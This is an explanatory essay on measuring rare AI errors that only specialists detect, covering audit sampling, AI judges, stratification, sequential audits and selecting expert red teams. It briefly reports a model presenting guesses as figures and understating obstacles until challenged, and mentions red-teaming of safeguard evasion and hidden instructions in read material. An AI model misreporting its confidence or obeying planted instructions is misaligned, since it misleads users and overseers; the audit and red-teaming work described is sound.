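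If none of the 1,600 excluded documents is relevant, Grossman and Cormack put the upper limit at 0.23%. The rule of three would give 0.19%. Their limit is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. For 98,000 passed answers, 0.23% is about 225 errors.

Detection rates multiply across stages. If software finds 70% of the relevant documents and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the whole process finds 49%. In the example, the screen flags 10% of the specialist-only errors. If specialists read every flagged answer but caught 60% of the errors instead of all of them, the two stages together would catch 6%.

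Grossman and Cormack also want the samples shuffled together and given to an independent reviewer who doesn't know which sample each document came from. In an AI audit, this would stop specialists from checking answers less carefully because they know the screen has passed them. The reviewer also has to be a specialist, since a generalist would miss most of the errors the screen missed.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

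In the half-and-half split, a flagged answer has a 7.5% chance of reaching a specialist and a passed answer a 0.15% chance. An auditor can give every answer its own chance of selection, as long as the auditor knows each chance and none of them is zero. The estimate is then

number of errors = the sum of 1/*π* over all errors found,

where *π* is the chance that the auditor had of selecting that answer. An error with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors when it turns up and as nothing when it doesn't, so it adds one to the total on average. The same is true of every other error, so the estimate is right on average however uneven the chances are. Reading only flagged answers breaks the method because a passed answer has a chance of zero, and no weight can represent an answer that the auditor could never have drawn.

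In importance sampling, the auditor raises the chance of selecting the answers that are likely to matter most. Pinterest uses this method to measure what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that a post's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant keeps the chance above zero for posts with very low scores, and posts with no score get the day's median score.

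The risk score decides only which posts to look at. A separate AI model labels them, and the weights correct for the uneven selection. If the risk score gets worse, the estimate should become less precise but not biased. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone.

Pinterest can label 10,000 to 100,000 posts per policy each day because a model does the labelling. Policy experts check the model's prompt and supply test cases, on which its accuracy was within about 3% of the human reviewers'. A model might not be able to label errors that only specialists can detect. The weights correct for which answers the auditor selected, but not for mistakes in the labels.

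*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), a paper from Amazon, tested a method on much smaller samples. The method gives each stratum its proportional share of the reviews and favours high-risk items within it. One of the company's own models made errors on 0.44% of items, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two errors. With 500 labels, the method was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling, so a random sample would have needed about 3,200 labels to be equally precise. Importance sampling without strata was 4.2 times as efficient as random sampling.

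The gain from importance sampling depends on how good the risk score is. On a small set of breast cancer data with a poor score, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient, apparently because each stratum kept its share of the reviews regardless of the scores. An auditor who uses fields of knowledge as strata would get the same protection against a risk score that wrongly rates a whole field as safe.

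### When one error decides the estimate

When a screen misses an error, it gives the answer a low risk score, and the auditor then gives that answer a small chance of selection and a large weight. Suppose the auditor in the example trusts the screen more and assigns 250 reviews to flagged answers and 50 to passed ones. Each flagged answer now has a weight of 8 and each passed answer a weight of 1,960.

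The specialists will find about 12 errors among the flagged answers, which together count as about 100 in the estimated total. If they find no errors among the 50 passed answers (a 63% chance), the estimate is about 100. If they find one (a 29% chance), it is about 2,060, and that single error accounts for 95% of it. If they find two, it is about 4,020. Over many audits the estimates average out to the true number, 1,000, but no single audit gets close to it.

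Dobi and colleagues report the same weakness at Pinterest, where a few posts with large weights can move the daily estimate, especially when violations are very rare. They therefore report an effective sample size alongside the estimate:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

When all the weights are equal, this is the number of reviews. For the 250-and-50 split it is about 52, so the 300 reviews are worth about 52 equally weighted ones. For the even split it is about 156.

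Dropping the one heavily weighted error as an outlier, or capping its weight, would make the estimates more stable but too low on average. That error is the audit's only sign of a problem in 98% of the output, so it would be better to review more passed answers.

### Adding the judge's verdicts to the estimate

So far the AI judge has only helped to choose what specialists read. Its verdicts on all the other answers can also go into the estimate. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the auditor averages the judge's verdicts over everything and then corrects for the judge's average mistake on the specialist sample:

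error rate = (judge's average over all answers) + (average of specialist's verdict − judge's verdict, over the sample),

where a verdict is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

Suppose a judge marks 20% of 10,000 answers as wrong. Specialists read a random 200 of them and find that 27% are wrong, while the judge had marked 24% of the same 200 as wrong. The judge's figure was 3 percentage points too low on this sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 answers is 20% + 3%, or 23%. The specialists' 27% is probably too high, because the judge marked a larger share of answers as wrong in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample was unusually bad.

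If answers have unequal chances of selection, the auditor divides each correction by that answer's chance of selection, *π*. Statisticians call the result a doubly robust estimate, because it is valid if either the predictions or the chances of selection are right. The auditor sets the chances and so knows them, which makes the estimate valid even with a bad judge, although a bad judge doesn't make it more precise.

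In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (May 2026), Kim calculates how much this method reduces the number of human reviews needed. The reduction depends on *R*², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With a very large number of AI verdicts, the auditor needs 1 − *R*² times as many human reviews as without the judge. Suppose a study would normally need 200 human reviews and *R*² is 0.7. With 2,000 AI verdicts it needs 65, and more AI verdicts can't reduce that below 60. If *R*² is zero, it still needs all 200.

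For rare errors, *R*² can be low even when the judge is good. The next table applies Kim's formula to 100,000 answers with a 1% error rate. It shows how many specialist reviews are needed with a judge to match the precision of 300 reviews without one.

| Judge's catch rate | Judge's false alarm rate | *R*² | Specialist reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.003 | 299 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.16 | 252 |
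| 90% | 5% | 0.13 | 261 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.42 | 173 |

The first row is the screen from the running example, whose 100,000 verdicts save one specialist review. The judge in the third row catches nearly every error but saves only 13% of specialist reviews, because more than four-fifths of its flags are false alarms.

Using the judge can even make the estimate worse. Without weighting, the verdicts of the screen in the first row would add so much noise that the auditor would need about 850 specialist reviews instead of 300. The auditor can prevent this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight estimated from the specialist sample. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, and the estimate is then the specialists' average. The best weight for this screen is about 0.04.

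An AI judge may deserve a high weight in one field and none in another. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) splits the outputs into strata and estimates a separate weight for the judge in each. One test used ratings of whether a model's summaries contained only what the source document supported. With 300 human ratings, the method had about the same margin of error as 600 human ratings without the AI judge.

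Kim also calculates how many human reviews an auditor can save by moving them to the strata where the judge is weak. The saving is up to 12.9% when *R*² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, but little more than 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. A poor division can add far more reviews than a good one saves. In an example with two equal strata and *R*² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best plan needs 94 human reviews, while a plan that favours the stratum where the judge is reliable needs 195 for the same precision.

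These methods need care when errors are rare. Fisch and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only as samples become large. If a judge flags nothing and specialists find nothing in 300 answers, the formula gives an error rate of zero with no margin of error, although the true rate could still be 1%.

The formula also treats the human verdicts as correct, which Kim acknowledges is a pragmatic choice. Suppose a developer measures *R*² in a pilot staffed by generalists. The judge and the generalists miss the same specialist-only errors, so they agree well, *R*² looks high, and the developer plans for few human reviews. If generalists also do those reviews, the method will precisely estimate how many errors generalists would find, leaving out the specialist-only errors.

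### Strata from AI labels

An auditor can also use AI verdicts only to sort outputs into strata, and base the estimate on human checks alone. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) tested this on knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple facts. The researchers had four open models judge whether each fact was true, then grouped the facts by average vote. Human annotators checked facts from each group until the margin of error was five percentage points.

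This reduced human annotation work by 11% to 54% compared with methods that did not use AI votes. The largest saving was on a collection of sports facts, where annotators had to check an average of 54 facts instead of 116. On facts from DBpedia, a broad database drawn from Wikipedia, they had to check 195 instead of 224, and the AI votes explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between groups of facts. Perfect grouping would have cut the number to 46.

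The DBpedia results also show why the researchers did not use the AI verdicts directly. The true accuracy was 85%, but the estimate from one model's verdicts was 47%. When the researchers used the votes of all four models only to form strata, the human checks gave an average estimate of 87%.

In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues checked an LLM judge's labels of how relevant documents were to search queries, using those same labels to form the strata. Stratifying cut the number of human checks by up to 85% in some tests and by only 12% in another. In a few it did worse than random sampling. On one collection, estimating the judge's agreement with people took 3,025 checks with two strata and 1,298 with none. Merlo and colleagues think this was because the judge had labelled more than 85% of the documents irrelevant,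 which put them all in one stratum.

A screen for rare errors creates the same imbalance because it passes nearly everything. In the running example, the passed stratum contains 98% of the answers and 90% of the errors. Stratifying by the screen's verdict and allocating reviews in proportion to stratum size lowers the standard error of the estimated total by less than 1%. A Neyman allocation could not do much better, because almost all of the uncertainty is in the passed stratum.

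### Audits that follow up what they find

Specialists who find an error want to look for more like it. Suppose an oncologist reads 30 random dosing answers and finds three errors, all about infants. The oncologist then asks for 20 more answers about infants and finds that all of them are wrong. The follow-up has exposed a serious failure, but the combined result, 23 errors in 50 answers, is not a valid estimate of the overall error rate, because the oncologist chose the last 20 answers from the topic where they expected errors. The random sample alone gives an estimate of 10%. The auditor can't correct the combined figure with weights, because the answers chosen on a hunch had no known probability of selection.

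An audit also becomes less reliable if the auditor uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a model is wrong exactly 10% of the time, which the developer considers acceptable. An auditor who reads 20 random answers and runs an ordinary significance test has a 4% chance of wrongly concluding that the error rate is above 10%. If the auditor runs the test after every answer and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance rises to 9% within the first 20 answers and keeps rising as the audit continues. Ordinary confidence intervals fail too, because their 95% guarantee holds only if the results did not influence the sample size.

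*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) gives a test that allows both kinds of freedom. The developer claims that the model reaches a given accuracy, say 90%, in every group of inputs above a minimum size. The auditor bets against this claim with imaginary money, starting with $1. For each check, the auditor picks a group that might be failing and draws an answer from it at random. One possible bet triples the money if the answer is wrong and multiplies it by 7/9 if the answer is right.

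If the model is right 90% of the time in that group, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If the model is better than that, the auditor loses money on average. So if the developer's claim is true, no way of choosing groups or deciding when to stop can give the auditor an expected profit. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so an auditor who reaches $20 can stop at once and reject the claim. Three errors in a row would be enough ($27), as would four errors in the first nine answers ($23).

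The auditor has to choose the group before seeing the answer and can't pick an answer already known to be wrong. In the version that worked best, the auditor sizes each bet according to the failure rate seen so far and spreads the money over different starting points, since finding a failing group may take a while.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on software that extracts information about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The required accuracy was 83%. The software agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. An automatic auditor that was not given the categories learned to focus its checks on the weak ones, and it needed fewer checks than sampling plans fixed in advance. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who knew from the start where the model was failing could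 reject the claim that it was accurate enough after about 15 to 25 answers.

This test can show that a failing group exists, but estimating the model's average error rate requires a separate random sample. The groups in these experiments made up at least 5% of the inputs, so a failure that affects one answer in a thousand would be harder to find.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. The auditor decides beforehand how many checks should be enough to find a failing group, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before reaching that number. Even then, a pass shows only that this auditor's search method did not find a failing group. In the simulations, models with a built-in weakness often passed when the auditor used a fixed sampling plan. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining experts' knowledge of likely failures with automatic search.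 The person who scores the answers also needs that knowledge.

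## Choosing a red team for its expertise

A random audit finds mistakes only as often as they occur in ordinary use. Suppose one question in 100,000 asks whether a breastfeeding mother can take a certain medicine, and the model always gets it wrong. An auditor would need to check about 300,000 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing this mistake. A doctor who treats newborns and suspects that the model is weak on the subject could find it with one question. Developers use red teams for searches like this, which are groups of people who try to make a model fail instead of grading a sample of its output. Their members can follow a hunch, invent unusual cases and find kinds of error that nobody had thought to list.

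But a red team can't measure an error rate. If the doctor asks 40 questions about breastfeeding and gets 12 wrong answers, the 30% depends on which questions the doctor chose. A more skilled tester would get a higher figure from the same model, and a tester from the wrong field might get zero. OpenAI built some tests from cases its earlier models had handled badly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the error rates on those tests do not represent average use. The rule of three doesn't apply to a red team either, so 300 failed attempts to find an error don't show that the error rate is below 1%.

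### Covering the fields that matter

A red team of ten excellent cardiologists would leave a gap if the model also answers questions about babies. To avoid such gaps, a developer can list the fields where errors would matter, weight each by the harm that undiscovered errors could cause there, and mark which fields each candidate can judge. The developer first picks the candidate whose fields have the largest total weight, then crosses those fields off and picks the candidate who covers the most remaining weight, repeating this until the team is full.

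| Field | Weight | Candidates who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for childhood cancer | 34 | Paediatric oncologist |
| Medicines while breastfeeding | 22 | Neonatologist, pharmacist |
| Feeding newborns | 16 | Neonatologist |
| Nutrition in old age | 12 | Geriatrician |
| Drug interactions in old age | 10 | Geriatrician, pharmacist |
| Contact lens care | 6 | Optometrist |

In this example, the neonatologist (a doctor who treats newborns) covers 38 points and is chosen first. The oncologist adds 34. The pharmacist covers 32 points alone, but the neonatologist has already covered 22 of them, so the pharmacist would add only 10. The geriatrician adds 22 and is chosen third. Together these three cover 94 of the 100 points. Choosing the three candidates with the highest individual totals would replace the geriatrician with the pharmacist and cover only 82.

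Adding the best next candidate each time always produces a team that covers at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the weight that the best team of the same size would cover, but it doesn't always produce the best team. For a short list, a computer can find the best team by comparing all of them. With 20 candidates and four places, there are 4,845 possible teams.

The result depends on the accuracy of the marks in the table. Candidates may overstate their expertise. In Hartmann's pronoun study, raters who declared expertise in English did no better than anyone else. A developer can check by testing each candidate on a few seeded errors from every field they claim. The list of fields may also have gaps, because the developer's own staff usually draw it up. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, write that OpenAI's internal teams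 first choose the areas to test, and outside testers then help to narrow or broaden the selection. A pharmacist might point out, for example, that the list omits veterinary medicines.

### When to add a second specialist

In the table, a field counts as finished once one person covers it, although specialists miss errors too. Suppose each specialist finds 60% of the detectable errors in their field, and different people miss errors independently. The team already has a neonatologist, an oncologist and a geriatrician, and there are three candidates for the fourth place.

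| Candidate | Weight of their fields | Share of errors still undiscovered | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paediatric oncologist | 34 | 40% | 8.2 |
| Pharmacist | 32 | 40% | 7.7 |
| Optometrist | 6 | 100% | 3.6 |

The second oncologist adds more than twice as much as the optometrist, who would be the first person to cover contact lenses. In general, if all specialists have the same catch rate *s*, a second specialist in a field with weight *W*₁ is worth more than a first in a field with weight *W*₂ when

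*W*₁ × (1 − *s*) > *W*₂.

Here the left side is 34 × 0.4, or 13.6, and the right side is 6. The optometrist would be the better choice only if specialists found more than 82% of the errors in their fields. A second specialist is therefore most useful in a high-risk field where errors are hard to find.

This calculation is too generous if the two oncologists trained at the same hospital and overlook the same things, so it makes sense to choose the second from a different country or school of practice. Specialists can reach different conclusions. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model's help with hazardous work as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the result would have depended heavily on which chemist Anthropic chose if it had asked only one.

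### Whom developers choose

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the company matches testers to the risks it expects from each model. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and bias mattered more. The paper also lists medicine and law as areas to test and suggests asking whether the model has become more overconfident or invents more citations, which comes close to searching for errors that only specialists can detect.

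Red teams have grown, according to system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o mentions more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) reports that over 400 testers and experts worked more than 5,000 hours, or roughly 12 hours each.

Most of that work concerned deliberate misuse. The priorities for GPT-5 were planning violent attacks, getting around safeguards, hiding malicious instructions in material the model reads, and biological weapons. OpenAI chose 25 people from defence, intelligence and security work to test attack planning. Two other groups spent two weeks on hidden instructions and reported 47 findings, of which OpenAI considered 10 notable. These choices were sensible for those risks, but 400 testers with this assignment provide almost no evidence about whether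 the model gives bad advice on chemotherapy. Microsoft's red team, which also tested GPT-5, included harmful advice among its 18 areas, but its 70 or more members were security and safety experts, and software generated most of its nearly one million test conversations.

Later cards suggest the same priorities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions red teams for cybersecurity and biology, as well as feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners, some of whom may have been specialists. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to a small number of partners in April 2026, Anthropic recruited over a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, to judge whether the model could help someone cause mass harm.

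Developers can recruit large numbers of professionals to work on ordinary uses of AI when they want to. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reports that the resulting update produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. A similar effort in medicine would have to divide its experts among many more subfields.

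Specialists may also become harder to find as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need increasing knowledge to judge the risk of a model's output correctly. A tester with enough expertise for one model may be little better than a generalist at reviewing its successor.

### What European rules require

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations, according to *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

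Besides running their own tests, those companies must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, a requirement quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The staff who run the internal tests apparently need qualifications too, since the template for complying with the code in METR (2025) has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams and outside evaluators.

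The qualifications a red team needs depend on the risk being tested. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that are compulsory by default: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore appoint excellent evaluators for all four without consulting a specialist such as a paediatric oncologist.

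*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, also lists two exceptions, which apply when the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or when the developer can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second is understandable, since a developer can't hire people who don't exist or aren't available. But it is most likely to apply where expertise is scarcest, which is also where the developer's own staff are least able to replace the missing evaluator.

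### Do experts find different errors?

Very few published studies have had specialists and non-specialists search the same model and counted what each group found. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a small comparison. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

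The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed fine technical points, such as that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways involved a trade-off, which the model had not mentioned.

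With five teams, the result could easily have been the opposite. The result also measures the quality of a finished plan, not the number of errors each team caught. A flawed plan can still score well if the graders don't notice the flaw or consider it minor.

Anthropic's other red-team exercises provide more direct, though less systematic, evidence. The model gave optimistic plans that understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then it readily revised them. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their own work. The errors included figures that turned out to be guesses and quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Specialists are therefore valuable partly because they know which confident statements to question.

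People who test a model outside their own field may also rate it too highly. Several experts who tried Claude Mythos Preview independently said that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might arise partly because errors are hard to recognise outside one's field. A developer should therefore record which fields each tester is qualified to judge, and treat the tester's praise for the model's work in other fields as weak evidence.

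Older research compares the criteria people use to judge AI answers rather than the errors they find. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026, first posted in 2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write such criteria, and had five models write criteria for the same tasks. The experts wanted correct facts and tried to prevent lasting misconceptions. The ordinary users cared more about presentation and ease of use, and the models' criteria mostly covered whether the answer had followed the instructions.

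All three groups wrote criteria twice, once after reading only the question and again after reading an answer. The experts often thought of their factual requirements from the question alone. After reading the answer, all three groups wrote criteria about what it contained, so their lists became more alike. This suggests asking specialists to write down what a good answer must contain before they see the model's answer. Otherwise, a reviewer following a fluent explanation of how to treat a constipated baby may not notice that the warning about water is missing.

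### Expertise without a qualification

Some errors are obvious to anyone who grew up in a place but very hard for other people to notice. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether AI judges can find such errors. Researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada collected 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the relevant country.

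In one example, a story set in Indonesia uses the scent of jasmine to make a city seem pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. In another, a character in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Neither story has to contain a false fact. A model also wrote that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. An automatic check accepted this because it fitted the documented fact that Korean garlic bread is often sweet, but the Korean readers marked it as wrong.

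Two native speakers and two AI models separately marked errors in each text. The researchers kept an error only if all the people who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 marked passages. They then tested ten models as judges, and the best caught 48% of the errors that people had originally found. The six strongest judges caught between 36% and 72% of ordinary language mistakes, but between 19% and 31% of cases of missing cultural context. Newer models may do better, but missing details are hard to spot for the same reason that missing medical warnings are.

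The researchers also gave one of the judges definitions and examples of each kind of error. Its catch rate rose from 34% to 39%, though a larger share of its flags were wrong. When they gave it examples of only the obvious kinds, its catch rate fell for four of the five subtle ones. If people react in the same way, a list of known errors could make a red team worse at finding new ones. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks.

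Obvious mistakes may also distract reviewers. Subtle errors made up 70% of the errors people found in the American texts but only 36% in the Bengali ones, which contained many more obvious language mistakes. The researchers suggest that these mistakes drew readers' attention away from subtler problems. A developer could have software or a generalist correct the language before a specialist reads the text.

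The 44 readers don't represent everyone in their countries. The researchers recruited mainly through universities, so the readers were probably younger and better educated than average. A student in Dhaka might not notice a mistake about a village wedding. So "Bangladesh" could need several rows in the coverage table, as "medicine" does.

### Specialists nobody selected

A widely used model has far more specialists among its users than any red team could include. A pharmacist who asks about a familiar drug may notice a wrong dose that no tester thought to look for. A report of the error then has to reach someone at the company who can act on it.

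*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that the reporting systems existed, or which one to use for a given flaw, and a pharmacist is even less likely to know. The organisations were mostly AI companies, universities, security bodies and policy groups, and none was a professional body for doctors, pharmacists or lawyers.

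The scope of the reporting systems is another obstacle. Anthropic's and Google's forms, and one of OpenAI's two, accept vulnerabilities, security professionals' term for weaknesses that could lead to an incident. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report such weaknesses, attract people who are good at breaking software. Wrong advice about a drug may not qualify, even if it could do more harm than a trick for getting around a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues want every kind of flaw to be in scope, as they did in their 2025 work. Their free reporting tool, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and can send one report to several companies and databases.

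Some people who notice an error have reasons not to report it. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. A doctor may worry about revealing details of a patient, or about admitting they relied on a chatbot. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes how researchers who test models deliberately fear losing accounts they need for their work, because companies did not state clearly which tests broke their rules. It also mentions an artist whose independent tests showed that the image generator Midjourney had a plagiarism problem. Longpre and colleagues still consider legal protection essential for researchers acting in good faith. Promising not to suspend or sue them is a small burden for a developer, and the promise would be more useful to specialists if it covered people who report factual errors as well as security researchers.

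The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers that half of all users would recognise as wrong, and one in 20 of the people who notice an error reports it. The developer receives about 25 reports. Now suppose it gives 1,000 wrong answers that only specialists would recognise as wrong. If 2% of users are specialists in the field, and they catch 60% of the errors and report them at the same rate, the developer can expect 0.6 reports and will often receive none. One complaint from a specialist may therefore indicate as many errors as dozens of complaints from the public.

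In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measures whether the new model makes any error in its answer and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Both measures are useful because a model can stop making one mistake and make another. But the test set consists of errors that users noticed, so an error that only a specialist can detect will be in it only if a specialist was using ChatGPT at the time and flagged it.

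### From a finding to an error rate

A red team's finding or a user's complaint shows that an error exists. To learn how common it is, the developer has to return to random sampling, with the new problem as its own stratum.

Suppose the red team's neonatologist reports the 12 wrong answers about taking medicines while breastfeeding. A second specialist should first confirm that they are wrong. The auditor should then define the new stratum by the question, not by the error. If the stratum is "questions about taking medicines while breastfeeding", software or a generalist can tell which outputs belong without knowing whether an answer is right. If it were "answers that recommend an unsafe medicine", only a specialist could tell which answers belong, and all of them would be wrong by definition.

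The auditor searches the past month's 100,000 answers, excluding the red team's conversations, and finds 400 on the subject. The neonatologist reads 60 of the 400, chosen at random, and finds 3 errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, or about 20 wrong answers a month, though the true number could plausibly be from 4 to 56. The red team's rate was higher, at 30%, because the neonatologist had designed its questions to be hard.

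If the 60 answers contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5%. If nobody has asked about the subject yet, there are no answers to sample, and the red team's finding is the only evidence. That finding may be enough reason to correct the model before a hospital or pharmacy starts using it.

A developer can also turn the red team's questions into an automatic test for later models. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on the testers' prompts and used another copy of GPT-4 to check whether the system handled them according to its rules. For a medical error, the automatic grader would need the specialist's correct answer and an explanation, because it might otherwise make the same mistake as the model. New variations also need checking, because changing the baby's age from three months to three years can change the right answer.

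If the developer trains the model on these questions, a good score on them shows little about the model's accuracy in the rest of the field. The neonatologist should then ask new questions, including some about related medicines, and read a fresh random sample of the corrected model's answers.
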